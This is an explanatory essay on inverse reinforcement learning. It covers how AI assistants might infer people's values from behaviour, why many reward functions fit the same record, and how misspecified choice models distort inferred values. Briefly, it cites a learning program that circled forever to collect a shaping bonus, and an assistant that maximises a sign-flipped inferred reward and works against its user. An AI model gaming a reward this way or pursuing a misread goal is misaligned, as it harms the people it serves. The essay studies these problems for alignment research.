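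The maximum-entropy method starts with guessed weights, works out how a person with those weights would behave, and compares the resulting totals with the recorded ones. It then raises the weight on any feature that the record has more of, and repeats. With a weight of 0 on overtime, it would predict two and a half late evenings a week. The record has four, so the weight rises until the prediction matches, at 1.39. This is the same number as before because, for linear rewards, maximising entropy and maximising the likelihood of the choices are the same calculation. Rawat and Rust describe a 2010 refinement of the method as nearly identical to dynamic discrete choice.

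The maximum-entropy version also spreads probability over whole sequences of decisions, which fixes an error. Suppose three routes to the airport are equally good, and two of them share their first road. A method that applies the noisy-choice rule separately at each junction, using the value of the best continuation, predicts a 50% chance of the first route and 25% for each of the others. It would therefore wrongly infer that a driver who used all three equally prefers the two that share a road. The maximum-entropy method gives each route a probability of one third.

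Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian version infers a probability distribution over reward functions instead of choosing one. It starts with a prior probability for every possible reward function and updates it with each recorded choice, as in the overtime calculation but over a continuous range of hypotheses. The prior can include background knowledge, such as the fact that in many problems most states have rewards close to zero. They also prove that Ng and Russell's margin method is a special case, equivalent to reporting the single most probable reward function under a prior of this kind.

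They tested the method on random decision problems with between 10 and 1,000 states, using simulated agents that had not quite learned to act optimally. Its estimates were substantially closer to the true rewards than those of Ng and Russell's method, and plans based on its estimates lost less reward.

A Bayesian system can report its uncertainty to its developers, but it still has to act. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the plan that is best for the average reward function has the smallest expected loss. In the overtime example, the averages are 0.95 for staying and 0.05 for going home, so the assistant would book the parent for overtime every evening, despite a 5% chance that she wants the opposite. Their proof covers a system that has to commit to a plan with the evidence it has, but an assistant that could ask her would usually do better to ask first.

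### Taxi drivers, map users and pedestrians

Route choice is a good test for these methods because roads are easy to describe and drivers leave long records. In *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues learned the route preferences of 25 taxi drivers from more than 100,000 miles of driving. Rawat and Rust report that the maximum-entropy method correctly predicted nearly 80% of the Pittsburgh taxi routes that researchers had held back from training.

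*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, Abueg and colleagues, 2023) applied this approach worldwide. According to Rawat and Rust, the model has 360 million parameters and learned from 110 million trips how travellers trade off factors such as traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. It improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%, and Rawat and Rust know of no larger published use of IRL in a real setting.

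Recent work has also made the choice model more realistic. Standard IRL assumes that people plan all the way to the end of a task, which people moving through traffic don't do. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) studied 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway. They started from an *adversarial* method, in which one neural network learns to tell real choices from imitations and another learns to produce imitations that the first classifies as real. The reward function comes from the first network. They added several planners that share this reward function but plan over different lengths of time (from 2.4 to 4.8 seconds on the highway), and a component that weights each planner according to the situation.

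On episodes held back from training, the model's top prediction matched the participant's action 65% of the time for pedestrians and 72% for drivers, compared with 55% and 63% for the standard method. The model's reward function was consistent with the standard method's, so the improvement seems to come mostly from a better account of how people plan. The inferred foresight also correlated with participants' self-reported anxiety in one task and impulsivity in the other, which suggests it reflects something real about them.

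All three projects measure success by how well the system predicts or recommends actions. This is a weaker test than whether it has found what people value. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* states that a good fit to behaviour does not by itself recover the reward. Rawat and Rust add that relatively little work has been done on inferring the rewards of people who reason imperfectly. They consider this a real gap because programs that beat every human at chess and Go show that people are not perfect optimisers.

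### Values with names

Even a correct reward function may reveal little about people's values. The Google Maps model has 360 million parameters, and nobody can easily tell from them how much drivers care about safety. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues want a system to learn how much weight each person gives to each of several named values, so that people can read the result.

They split the problem into two parts. The first is what a value means in a particular setting. A *grounding function* takes an option, such as a route, and gives it one score per value, for how far it serves that value. The efficiency and sustainability scores of the city and highway routes earlier are an example. The second part is how much each value matters to a particular person. This is that person's *value system*, which they represent as a set of weights. For person j, the overall score of an option is

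w₁ × (score on value 1) + w₂ × (score on value 2) + …,

and people differ only in their weights, because everyone shares the same grounding function.

For decisions that unfold over time, they use a *multi-objective* Markov decision process, in which each action earns a list of rewards, one for each value, instead of a single reward. The score of a whole trip or shift on a value is the sum of its steps' scores on that value. Once a person's weights are used to combine the list into one number, the problem becomes an ordinary Markov decision process and the usual planning methods apply.

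The system learns the grounding function first. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues train it on comparisons, because watching people act optimally on a single value reveals too little. For example, someone who always picks option A over B and C doesn't show whether B is better than C. For each value, the training data contain pairs of action sequences, each with a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much better the first sequence serves that value than the second. They calculate this number with the same exponential formula as the noisy-choice rule. For the two routes, the city would get 0.57 against the highway on efficiency (slightly better) and 0.31 on sustainability (clearly worse). A neural network then learns scores that reproduce these numbers.

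The size of the difference matters because the scores have to be added up later. A system given only the fact that the city route was faster could not calculate whether the time saved was worth the extra fuel. People can't supply figures like 0.57 directly, so Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest asking them to rate each sequence on a scale and calculating the figures from the ratings.

In the second stage, the grounding function stays fixed and the system uses a maximum-entropy method to learn each person's weights from their behaviour. It estimates the weights, predicts how often someone with those weights would take each action in each state, compares this with how often the real person does, and adjusts the weights.

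People decide which values are on the list, and the method can't detect a missing one. They also have to agree on what each value means. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that people may not, since fairness can mean balanced give and take or an equal division of work. The survey in which Brazilians mostly linked travelling with pleasure and Britons linked it with freedom suggests that such disagreement is common. The method also assumes that people choose by their values and that other factors only break ties, so it can't account for the parent's fear of her manager overriding her values.

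### Firefighters and drivers in simulation

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested both stages on simulated agents whose true weights they knew. In the first test, a firefighter deals with a burning high-rise. The two values are professionalism, which means following good practice, and proximity, which means saving as many lives as possible whatever the conditions. Evacuating people scores the maximum of 1 on proximity, but its professionalism score drops by 0.2 with each step up in fire intensity. Finding out more about the building first scores 1 on professionalism and −0.5 on proximity. There are 1,200 states, and each run lasts 50 actions.

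The system learned the grounding function from 10,000 comparisons per value. When tested on random pairs of runs, the learned scores, combined with various weights, gave the same ranking as the true scores in more than 98% of cases. The second stage worked even better, recovering every weight to within about 0.002 for six agents that ranged from caring only about proximity to caring only about professionalism.

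The second test used part of the Shanghai road network, with 714 road segments and three values: sustainability (low fuel use), comfort and efficiency (short travel time). The scores depended linearly on each road's features, and the learned grounding function ranked every random pair of routes correctly. The researchers prove that in such a case, one more trip than the number of features could be enough, if the trips are well chosen. They used 7,000 comparisons per value because outside a simulation nobody knows in advance which trips to choose or whether the relationship is linear.

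For all ten simulated drivers, the learned weights reproduced the driver's routes exactly, apart from ties between equally good routes. Yet some of the weights were wrong:

| True weights (sustainability, comfort, efficiency) | Learned weights | Random pairs of routes ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.98 | 99.2% |
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.15, 0.41, 0.45 | 95.0% |
| 0, 0.67, 0.33 | 0.13, 0.70, 0.18 | 98.3% |
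| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.54, 0.32, 0.14 | 97.8% |
| 0.33, 0, 0.67 | 0.41, 0.02, 0.57 | 98.1% |

The driver in the second row does not care about sustainability at all, but the system gave it a weight of 0.15. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues explain that fuel use and travel time tend to rise together. In their simulation, driving on a residential street takes more fuel and time than driving the same distance on a primary road. A driver who wants to save time therefore also saves fuel, so the system can move weight from one value to the other without changing any route it predicts.

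The wrong weights do affect the last column. Its percentages come from random pairs of routes, including many that the driver would never take. For the driver in the second row, the system got one pair in twenty wrong. Such errors could start to affect the routes it recommends if that driver bought an electric car, or if a new road was fast but used a lot of fuel. Every simulated trip ended at the same place, and trips to other destinations might have helped the system distinguish some of the weights.

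These conditions are close to ideal for the method. The comparisons came from the true scores rather than human judges, and the simulated firefighters chose by the same noisy rule that the system assumed. In the second stage, the system also used each agent's exact policy, whereas a real application would have only a limited sample of a person's behaviour. The results show that the algorithm can recover weights when its assumptions hold. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues have tried a related method on real data for one-off choices, but say that experiments with real data on decisions over time have yet to be done.

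Another proposed extension would let the weights change with the situation, so that a driver could put efficiency first in general but sustainability first in densely populated areas. Evidence from daily life suggests that this would be more realistic, because the importance people give a value changes with what they are doing. But the system would then have to learn more weights from the same record.

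The developers might apply this method to the parent by listing achievement, family security and benevolence towards her family, and asking people to rate different working weeks on each. The system would then have to infer from her calendar how much weight she gives each value. But as long as the mortgage depends on her overtime, every late evening serves both achievement and family security, much as a fast road in the simulation saves both time and fuel. The system could give nearly all the weight to either one and still predict the same evenings.

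## Why one pattern of behaviour fits many values

Suppose the parent always chooses well by her own values, apart from the noise the choice model allows for. Suppose also that the developers have the right choice model, including the right β, and as many months of her calendar as they want. Even under these conditions, which are better than any real project would have, the developers may not be able to tell from the calendar what she values.

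### A third hypothesis about the overtime

In the earlier calculation, one week of evenings gave odds of 20 to 1 for "values career" over "values time with family". Now the developers add a third reward function, "values the family's security and earns for it". As long as the employer pays for overtime, this function also gives a late evening a reward of 1 and an early one a reward of 0. It therefore makes the same prediction as "values career", that she stays with probability 0.73. If the three hypotheses start out equally likely, the results are:

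| Hypothesis | Probability of the week's record | Belief after one week | Belief after two such weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values career | 0.077 | 0.49 | 0.499 |
| Values the family's security and earns for it | 0.077 | 0.49 | 0.499 |
| Values time with family | 0.0038 | 0.02 | 0.001 |

More evenings of the same kind would push the third row's probability towards zero, but they can't separate the first two rows. Each evening multiplies both of their probabilities by the same number, so after ten years they would still be equal, at almost exactly 0.5 each.

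A different kind of choice could distinguish between these hypotheses. Suppose the firm offers her a promotion that brings status but no change in pay or hours. Under "values career", accepting is worth 1 and declining 0, so she accepts with probability 0.73. Under "values the family's security", both options are worth the same, so she accepts with probability 0.5. If she accepts, belief in "values career" rises to 0.58 and belief in "values the family's security" falls to 0.40. If she declines, the two beliefs become 0.34 and 0.63 respectively.

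One promotion offer is weak evidence, and such offers are rare. The developers would learn faster from a change that affects every evening. Suppose the firm stopped paying for overtime but still promoted people who worked late. Under the security hypothesis, the person would then work late only half the time. Four late evenings out of five would favour "values career" by about 2.5 to 1, and four such weeks by about 36 to 1.

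### Rewards that behaviour cannot tell apart

Any recorded behaviour fits infinitely many reward functions, so the third hypothesis is not a special case. Mathematicians can describe many of these functions exactly.

The simplest reward that fits is a constant. If every action in every state is worth the same, every policy is optimal, including the parent's. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that if a person always takes a best action, no amount of further observation can rule this reward out. Under the noisy-choice rule, however, a constant reward makes a late evening as likely as not, so a long run of weeks with four late evenings each would be strong evidence against it.

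Amin and Singh also note that adding the same amount to every state's reward, or multiplying all rewards by a positive number, never changes what a perfect chooser does. They regard these differences as superficial, like the choice between dollars and cents.

Less obvious alternatives come from *reward shaping*, which means giving a learning program extra rewards to guide it towards a goal. These extra rewards can easily change the goal. In lecture slides, Klassen (2016) gives the example of a simulated bicycle that loses 1 point per step and gains 100 on arrival. If the designer adds 3 points for each step in the right direction, the best plan is to ride in circles and collect the bonus forever. This happened in a 1998 experiment, when a program that was rewarded for driving towards its goal, but not penalised for driving away, circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

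Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found which additions are safe. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds to the reward for each step

γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state).

The bicycle now gains points for moving towards the goal and loses them again for moving away, so riding in circles earns nothing extra. The addition changes the total value of each action from Q(s, a) to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). This subtracts the same number from every action available in a state, so the ranking of actions and the best policy stay the same. The noisy-choice probabilities also stay the same, because they depend only on differences between the actions' values. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the rewards, apart from multiplying them all by a positive number, can alter the best policy in some environment.

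This helps designers but is a problem for observers, because the formula can turn one account of a person's motives into another. Suppose overtime is worth 1 to the parent, going home is worth 0, and her discount factor γ is 0.9. Staying late puts an employee in the manager's favour the next day, and leaving on time puts them out of it. Set Φ to −1/0.9 for a day in favour and 0 for a day out of favour. The added term then takes 1 off the reward for staying, which cancels it, and adds about 1.11 to every day that she starts in favour.

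The new reward function describes someone who gets nothing from overtime and stays only to please the manager. She would still stay with probability 0.73, because a reward of 1.11 tomorrow, discounted by 0.9, is worth the same as the reward of 1 for overtime in the original function. We therefore couldn't distinguish the two reward functions using any calendar from this office.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out how much of a reward function remains undetermined when people follow a version of the noisy-choice rule. With n states and k actions, a reward function consists of n × k numbers. A person's policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, since the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves n numbers free, one for each state. Cao and colleagues prove that for any long-run values an observer assigns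 to the states, exactly one reward function produces both those values and the observed policy. When the parent can only stay or go home, there are two actions, so half of her reward function remains undetermined however long she is observed.

They describe the basic difficulty as separating immediate rewards from future ones. An action may be valuable in itself or for what it leads to. In a setting where it always leads to the same result, both kinds of value produce the same behaviour.

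### When the ambiguity matters

Some of this freedom does no harm, for instance to an assistant that only has to book the same evenings as before. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, turn this into a general test. An ambiguity is harmless for a given use if every reward function that fits the data gives the same result in that use. They then worked out what several kinds of data leave open, assuming an unlimited supply:

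| Data | What remains open | Always enough to find the best plan in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| All the best actions in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions best | Yes |
| Choices that follow the noisy-choice rule | Shaping, and how a reward divides among possible next states | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons between any two stretches of behaviour | Only rewards for steps that can't happen | Yes |
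| The same comparisons without noise | At least the scale, and in some environments much more | No |

The last two rows show that, surprisingly, noisy comparisons reveal more than noiseless ones. People who follow the noisy rule make more mistakes when two options are close in value, so the frequency of their mistakes shows how far apart the options are. Comparisons without noise show only the order. Knowing that the parent prefers a promotion to a pay rise, and a pay rise to nothing, does not reveal whether she would give up a guaranteed pay rise for an even chance of promotion. Skalse and colleagues stress that the advantage of noise depends on the mistakes following the assumed formula exactly.

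The answers in the last column hold only while the environment stays the same. Suppose the manager leaves, so staying late no longer wins anyone's favour. A parent who values overtime for itself still stays with probability 0.73. One who stayed to please the manager now has no reason to prefer either option, so the probability drops to 0.5.

This is consistent with the result of Ng and colleagues, which covers every environment and requires the addition to follow the formula for every possible step, including a late evening followed by a day out of favour. That step never occurred under the old manager, so a reward of 1.11 per day in favour could fit the whole record without following the formula for that step.

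The second row of the table contains a similar ambiguity. Suppose each late evening has a 1% chance of leading to an offer of promotion. Overtime might be worth 1 to the parent whatever happens next, or it might be worth 100 when an offer follows and nothing otherwise. Both accounts give an average value of 1, so both predict that the parent will work late on the same evenings. If the firm froze promotions, overtime would still be worth 1 under the first account but nothing under the second.

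Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. Wherever the chances of what happens next differ even slightly between the old environment and the new one, a reward function that fits the old behaviour perfectly can take any value in the new one. The theorem describes the worst case and assumes that rewards can depend on the next state. Still, it means that a perfect fit to past behaviour does not by itself guarantee anything about changed conditions. The same ambiguity arises when developers train a language model on examples of good conduct.

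Economists call a related problem the Lucas critique, after a 1976 argument by Robert Lucas. People adjust their decision rules when regulations change, so a model of their present rules can't predict the effect of new regulations. Cao and colleagues cite the critique to explain why finding a reward that fits the observed behaviour is often not enough.

### Predicting someone whose value is known

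Even if the developers knew what the parent valued, they might not be able to predict what she would do in a new setting. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) studied this problem for AI systems in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. They assume that an observer can see the outcome the system is trying to achieve, and that the system knows the true effects of its decisions in the environment where it learned. The observer can't see the system's model of how those effects come about.

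The main example is a medical system that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Recovery also depends on the patient's blood pressure, which has two levels. Of the 40% of patients who are naturally at the first level, all recover with B and half recover with A. The system now has to treat patients who take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at the first level. B might seem to be the better choice.

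But 60% of these patients would naturally be at the other level, and nobody has seen how they respond when a drug changes their level. Bellot and colleagues build two models that both match everything observed so far. In the first, 80% of all patients on the second drug recover with B and 20% with A. In the second, 40% recover with B and 80% with A. A system whose goal is for patients to recover would choose B under the first model and A under the second, and its past behaviour doesn't show which model it has.

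The observed 40% give B an advantage of 0.2 in the overall recovery rate (0.4 against 0.2). The unobserved 60% could change this by anything from −0.6 to +0.6, so the system may believe the true difference is anywhere between −0.4 and 0.8. An observer could rule out treatment A only if the observed advantage were larger than the unobserved share. Behaviour therefore predicts better when the new conditions were already common in the old environment.

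Bellot and colleagues show that observing a system that is competent in several environments can narrow the range of decisions it might make. But if the observer and the system know only that something about blood pressure has changed, and not how, past behaviour doesn't rule out any decision.

They also consider a system that has learned a proxy for recovery instead of recovery itself. If the observer knows nothing about how the two are related, the range again covers every possible value. If the proxy indicates health at least 90% of the time when the patient has recovered, the guaranteed limits on the difference widen only a little, from between −0.4 and 0.8 to between −0.64 and 0.82. The observer can therefore still make some predictions about a system that has learned a proxy, provided someone can say how closely the proxy follows what it stands for.

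### Observing people in different settings

Most of this ambiguity comes from observing an agent in a single setting, so the obvious remedy is to observe it in more than one. In an example from Amin and Singh, an agent in a grid always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may care only about x, or it may also like a square y that lies on the way. When the walls are moved, the agent stops at y whenever x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4. This shows that the agent values y, and roughly how much compared with x.

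They prove that an experimenter who can build any environment needs only a small number of them to learn an agent's rewards. The experimenter first offers the agent choices between pairs of states. One environment can test many pairs at once and eliminate half the candidates for the best state, and a similar search finds the worst. For every other state, the agent then chooses between that state for certain and a gamble between the best and the worst. Adjusting the odds until the agent switches gives the state's reward on a scale from 0 to 1. By my calculation, this takes about 20 environments for 100 states and a precision of 0.01.

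Amin and Singh call such complete control unrealistic, so they also tested an experimenter who can only move walls in a 10 × 10 grid and watches the agent in a series of the resulting mazes. They compared this with methods that use a single maze. On a reward scale from 0 to 10, the best of these single-maze methods misjudged the reward of at least one square by more than 5 on average.

Observers without any control can sometimes use existing differences between people or environments. Cao and colleagues prove that observing two people with the same reward function but different discount factors can be enough to recover that function up to a constant, as can observing behaviour in two sufficiently different environments. For example, a less patient colleague with a discount factor of 0.5 could help distinguish the two accounts of the parent's overtime. If overtime is worth 1 in itself, she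 stays with probability 0.73, as the parent does. If a day in favour is worth 1.11, she stays with probability 0.64, because tomorrow's favour counts for less with her.

Some pairs of environments are too similar to determine the reward. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that a pair fails if shaping the reward one way in the first environment and another way in the second produces the same new reward function. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) provide a check that developers can run in advance. The check puts the transition probabilities and discount factors of both environments in a matrix and calculates its rank, the number of independent columns. With n states, the data determine the reward up to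 a constant exactly when the rank is 2n − 1.

Rolland and colleagues also prove that in many realistic settings, no number of people or environments is enough to identify what people value. This happens whenever part of the situation, such as the weather or the stock market, changes regardless of what anyone does or what else is going on. The parent may love sunny days, but she can't bring them about by staying late or going home, so her choices don't show whether she does. That gap is harmless as long as nobody can change the weather she gets, but it would matter if an assistant could recommend a job in a sunnier city.

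All these results assume that the people share one reward function. A colleague on different pay terms might provide the variation the developers need, but she may have different values, and then her choices are evidence of her own values, not the parent's. Observing the parent before and after she changes jobs avoids this problem only if her values stay the same.

A developer often doesn't need to fully identify the reward function. Rolland and colleagues give conditions under which any reward function that fits two people in two environments also produces the best policy in a third. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, also work with the whole set of reward functions that fit. Adding a demonstrator never enlarges this set, and is certain to shrink it if the demonstrator visits new situations and chooses well enough there,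 but a constant reward still remains in the set.

### Asking, and assuming

The developers can't realistically stop the parent's overtime pay to see what she does, but they can ask her to compare two imaginary weeks, one with more status and one with more money. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources of data reduces the ambiguity when each rules out possibilities the other leaves open. The comparison does this by separating status from money, which always occur together in the calendar. This method assumes that she would answer as she would act.

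The other option is to decide in advance which explanations are more plausible. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent that moves from A to B, which may like B or dislike A. Among the reward functions that fit, they prefer those that change least often over time or combine only a few features. Rolland and colleagues show that a short list of features also makes the reward easier to identify. These assumptions are reasonable for many tasks, but they don't help determine what the parent values, since "values career" and "values the family's security" are equally simple and constant.

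A prior about this particular parent would settle which value the developers infer, perhaps too firmly. Two weeks of evenings were enough to overturn their earlier prior for "values time with family". But if they begin with odds of 9 to 1 for the family's security over career, the odds will still be 9 to 1 after a thousand ordinary evenings, even if the prior is wrong, because both values predict those evenings equally well.

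They may not have to choose between the hypotheses yet, because the assistant would book the same evenings under either one until her pay or her prospects change. It could keep both and ask her the first time they lead to different recommendations. This works only if the true explanation is on its list and the assistant recognises that the new situation differs from the old one in a way that matters.

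## Mistakes, false beliefs and gaps in the record

So far, the parent has chosen well by her own values, apart from random noise. Real people also make mistakes that follow a pattern, such as acting on false beliefs, putting off work they care about and misjudging risks. If the choice model leaves out such a mistake, the system has to explain it by adjusting the reward, and so treats the mistake as something the person values.

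A man in the 1930s might enjoy smoking without knowing that it harms him. If a day's smoking is worth 1 to him and β is 1, he chooses between 1 and 0 as far as he knows, so he smokes on 73% of days. The damage to his health would count for −3 if he knew about it. A system that knows the medical facts, and assumes that he does too, can explain his behaviour only if smoking has a total value of 1 to him. It might infer that he enjoys smoking four times as much as he does, or that he gives his health no weight. His real values give smoking a total of −2, and the system's model predicts that a man with those values would smoke on only 12% of days. The record of his choices is therefore evidence against his real values, and a longer record is stronger evidence against them.

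This is *misspecification*, an error in the assumed choice model that distorts the inferred value. It is worse than underdetermination in one respect, because the system discards the true value instead of keeping it among several that fit the behaviour equally well.

### A planner and a reward

An obvious repair is to have the system work out how people go wrong at the same time as what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't settle both. They divide the source of a person's behaviour into a reward function R and a *planner* p, which covers everything that turns the reward into action, including skill and bias. The planner takes a reward function and returns a policy:

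p(R) = policy.

An observer sees only the policy. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. For example, a planner could ignore the reward function and always return that policy. The parent's behaviour therefore cannot rule out any reward function unless the developers first restrict what her planner might be.

Here are five pairs that all predict the same calendar:

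| Planner | Reward | What an assistant maximising this reward would do |
|---|---|---|
| Pursues her values fairly well, with ordinary human biases | Her actual values | Help her |
| Treats every reward as if it were its negative, then plans as above | The negative of her actual values | Work against her |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she in fact does, 0 for anything else | Keep her doing exactly what she does now |
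| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she in fact does, 0 for anything else | Have her do anything else |
| Ignores the reward | 0 for everything | Nothing in particular |

Similarly, a perfectly rational parent who wants one outcome behaves exactly like a parent who wants the opposite and always chooses the worst way to get it.

The experiments that helped with underdetermination don't help here. If the firm offers her a promotion or stops paying for overtime, all five pairs still predict the same response, because each reproduces her whole policy, including what she would do in situations she hasn't faced yet. The possible error is also large, because whatever plan the assistant follows, some reward function that fits her behaviour makes that plan at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

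Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the problem with a poker game. Alice has a very strong hand, which Bob can beat only if he holds two particular cards, but Bob has been betting confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and think she will win because Bob is unlikely to hold those cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and think he will because he seems confident. Calling is sensible in both cases, even though the two reward functions are exact negatives of each other. Someone who could read the algorithm in Alice's head might see whether it used the cards or Bob's confidence, but would first have to know what each part of the algorithm stood for.

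### Why the simplest pair is no better

When many explanations fit, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing. Any pair that fits the parent's behaviour has to generate her policy, so it can't be much simpler than the policy. Each of the last three pairs in the table is that policy with a line or two of code added, so it is nearly as simple as a fitting pair can be. The second pair is the first with two minus signs added, so the two are about equally simple, and a preference for simplicity can't distinguish the parent's values from their negative.

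They also argue that the sensible pair is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify how far each choice is a mistake, which the policy doesn't reveal. In one experiment they cite, people's willingness to pay for goods shifted with the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair would have to specify the size of this bias for each product and person.

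This part of the argument is a conjecture. If human behaviour does come from something like goals and biases, a sensible pair could be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate the policy. The reasoning might also prove too much. Physicists divide the history of the universe into laws and starting conditions, and someone could invent equally silly divisions there, such as a law that lists everything that happens, but few people conclude from this that simplicity is useless in physics.

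The negative reward is still a problem despite this objection. In physics, two minus signs that cancel do no harm because people mostly want the predictions. But the assistant's developers want to take the reward out of the pair and maximise it by itself, and if that reward has the wrong sign, the assistant will do the opposite of what they intended.

### What people assume about each other

People work out each other's values from behaviour every day, and they often agree. Nobody who knew the parent would conclude that she wants her children to be poor and keeps failing to make them so. We assume that people mostly do what serves their aims, that parents usually care about their children, and that it is reasonable to pay more for better chocolate but not because of a social security number. Assumptions like these rule out most of the strange pairs.

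Armstrong and Mindermann accept this. Their theorem applies to human observers too, so if people succeed, they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and were not learned from observation. They call these *normative assumptions*, because they include a standard for what counts as approximately rational behaviour. A record of behaviour can't supply that standard. It can show that someone always starts work the night before a deadline, but not whether they do so out of weakness or because they like the pressure.

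The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The theorem shows that someone has to supply the assumptions, and both sides accept that the inference can work once someone has. Whether a true value exists is a separate question. The assumptions also vary between cultures. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 comparison in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour, and Americans consistently put more weight on character and Indians on circumstances. An American developer might therefore attribute the parent's late evenings to ambition, while an Indian developer might attribute them to a difficult manager. Shared intuitions are also least reliable in unfamiliar situations, where developers would most like a learned value to help.

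### Good predictions from the wrong values

Steinhardt and Evans, two machine-learning researchers, explain why a misspecified model often doesn't predict badly enough for developers to notice the problem.

A system can misread people's values when it doesn't know what they believed or forgot. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a system that assumes people know everything relevant infers that they wanted a walk. If someone keeps forgetting their passwords, a system that watches the keyboard may infer that they like resetting them. Similarly, in the vaccine case, a false belief made a frightened person look careless about safety.

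Long-term plans cause a different problem. Suppose someone spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A system that models the person as enjoying boring tasks predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A system that models the goal could get all 100 right, but if small errors in its model of the plan make it wrong on two days, it scores 98, which is worse than the system with the wrong theory. Steinhardt and Evans consider the reply that a system with the right goal would also predict finer details, such as which parts of the task the person does first. They point to a discouraging precedent in next-word prediction, where models that treated language as a plain sequence did better than models built on the grammatical trees that linguists describe.

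Gaps in the data make it harder to learn people's values from their behaviour. Internet companies have short snapshots of many people, but far fewer complete records of one person over years. Even a long record may cover only online activity. It might include a student reading course notes every evening but omit the exam and the internship that followed.

The wrong theory of the boring task eventually fails because it predicts that the person will carry on even when a shortcut to the goal appears. But Steinhardt and Evans also describe a case in which better prediction would never expose the error. Bob is a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a fully effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is in denial about the harm or thinks he would relapse anyway. "Bob values smoking" predicts his behaviour across a wide range of situations, real and imaginary. People who know about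 addiction may still conclude that he doesn't value it, and that a good assistant would not offer him cigarettes at random moments. They base this on their understanding of addiction, which is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense.

### How much error the standard models tolerate

Every choice model is wrong somewhere, so developers need to know which errors are harmless. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked this out for the three usual models, assuming unlimited data. The answer depends on whether the developers need only the best plan for the person or a correct ranking of all plans:

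| Assumed model | Errors tolerated if only the best plan matters | Errors tolerated if the whole ranking matters |
|---|---|---|
| People choose perfectly | None | None |
| Noisy-choice rule | Any departure that keeps the best action in each situation the most likely and gives every action some chance | A wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy (a version of the maximum-entropy method) | No simple description | A wrong setting for the amount of randomness |

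In the middle column, the noisy-choice rule is quite tolerant, because people's mistakes don't have to follow the exponential formula. But the 1930s smoker falls outside its limits, because by his own values he makes the wrong choice on most days. The rule also tolerates a wrong β, which is consistent with the earlier calculation, where doubling β halved the estimated reward for overtime but left it positive.

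None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong assumptions about what actions lead to. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that even an arbitrarily small error in the discount factor can lead to a reward that is not nearly correct. In 2022, Skalse and Abate had presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would give a nearly correct reward.

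The example of the parent's office shows how this can happen. As before, overtime is worth 1 to her in itself, her discount factor is 0.9, and working late puts her in the manager's favour the next day. Now suppose the developers assume a discount factor of 0.89. One reward function that then fits her behaviour gives overtime 891 and each day in favour −1,000, because 891 − 0.89 × 1,000 = 1. With her real discount factor, the total is 891 − 900 = −9, so an error of 0.01 makes going home look much better than working late, when working late is actually better for her.

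Those numbers would be implausible for a real office. Skalse and Abate accept that developers might avoid the problem by excluding such reward functions in advance, provided they don't also exclude the true one.

Skalse and Abate also prove that standard models can't guarantee an accurate reward if the observed policy is even slightly off, as it will be when developers estimate it from a limited record. Someone who stays late on 50.1% of evenings slightly prefers staying, and someone who stays on 49.9% slightly prefers going home, but an ordinary calendar covers too few evenings to distinguish them. Skalse and Abate's measure of error ignores the strength of a preference, so it counts confusing these two people as the largest possible mistake, even though neither would lose much by it. All these theorems describe the worst case. They show that developers have no guarantee of an accurate reward,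 but not how often IRL goes badly wrong in practice.

### When the record leaves something out

The parent's one early evening may have been for a school play that isn't in her calendar. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) studies records that omit something the decision-maker knew. In its example, doctors give treatment A to the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to the rest. If the data omit blood pressure, ordinary IRL may conclude that B is better and that a quarter of the decisions were mistakes, although the same data are consistent with every decision having been right.

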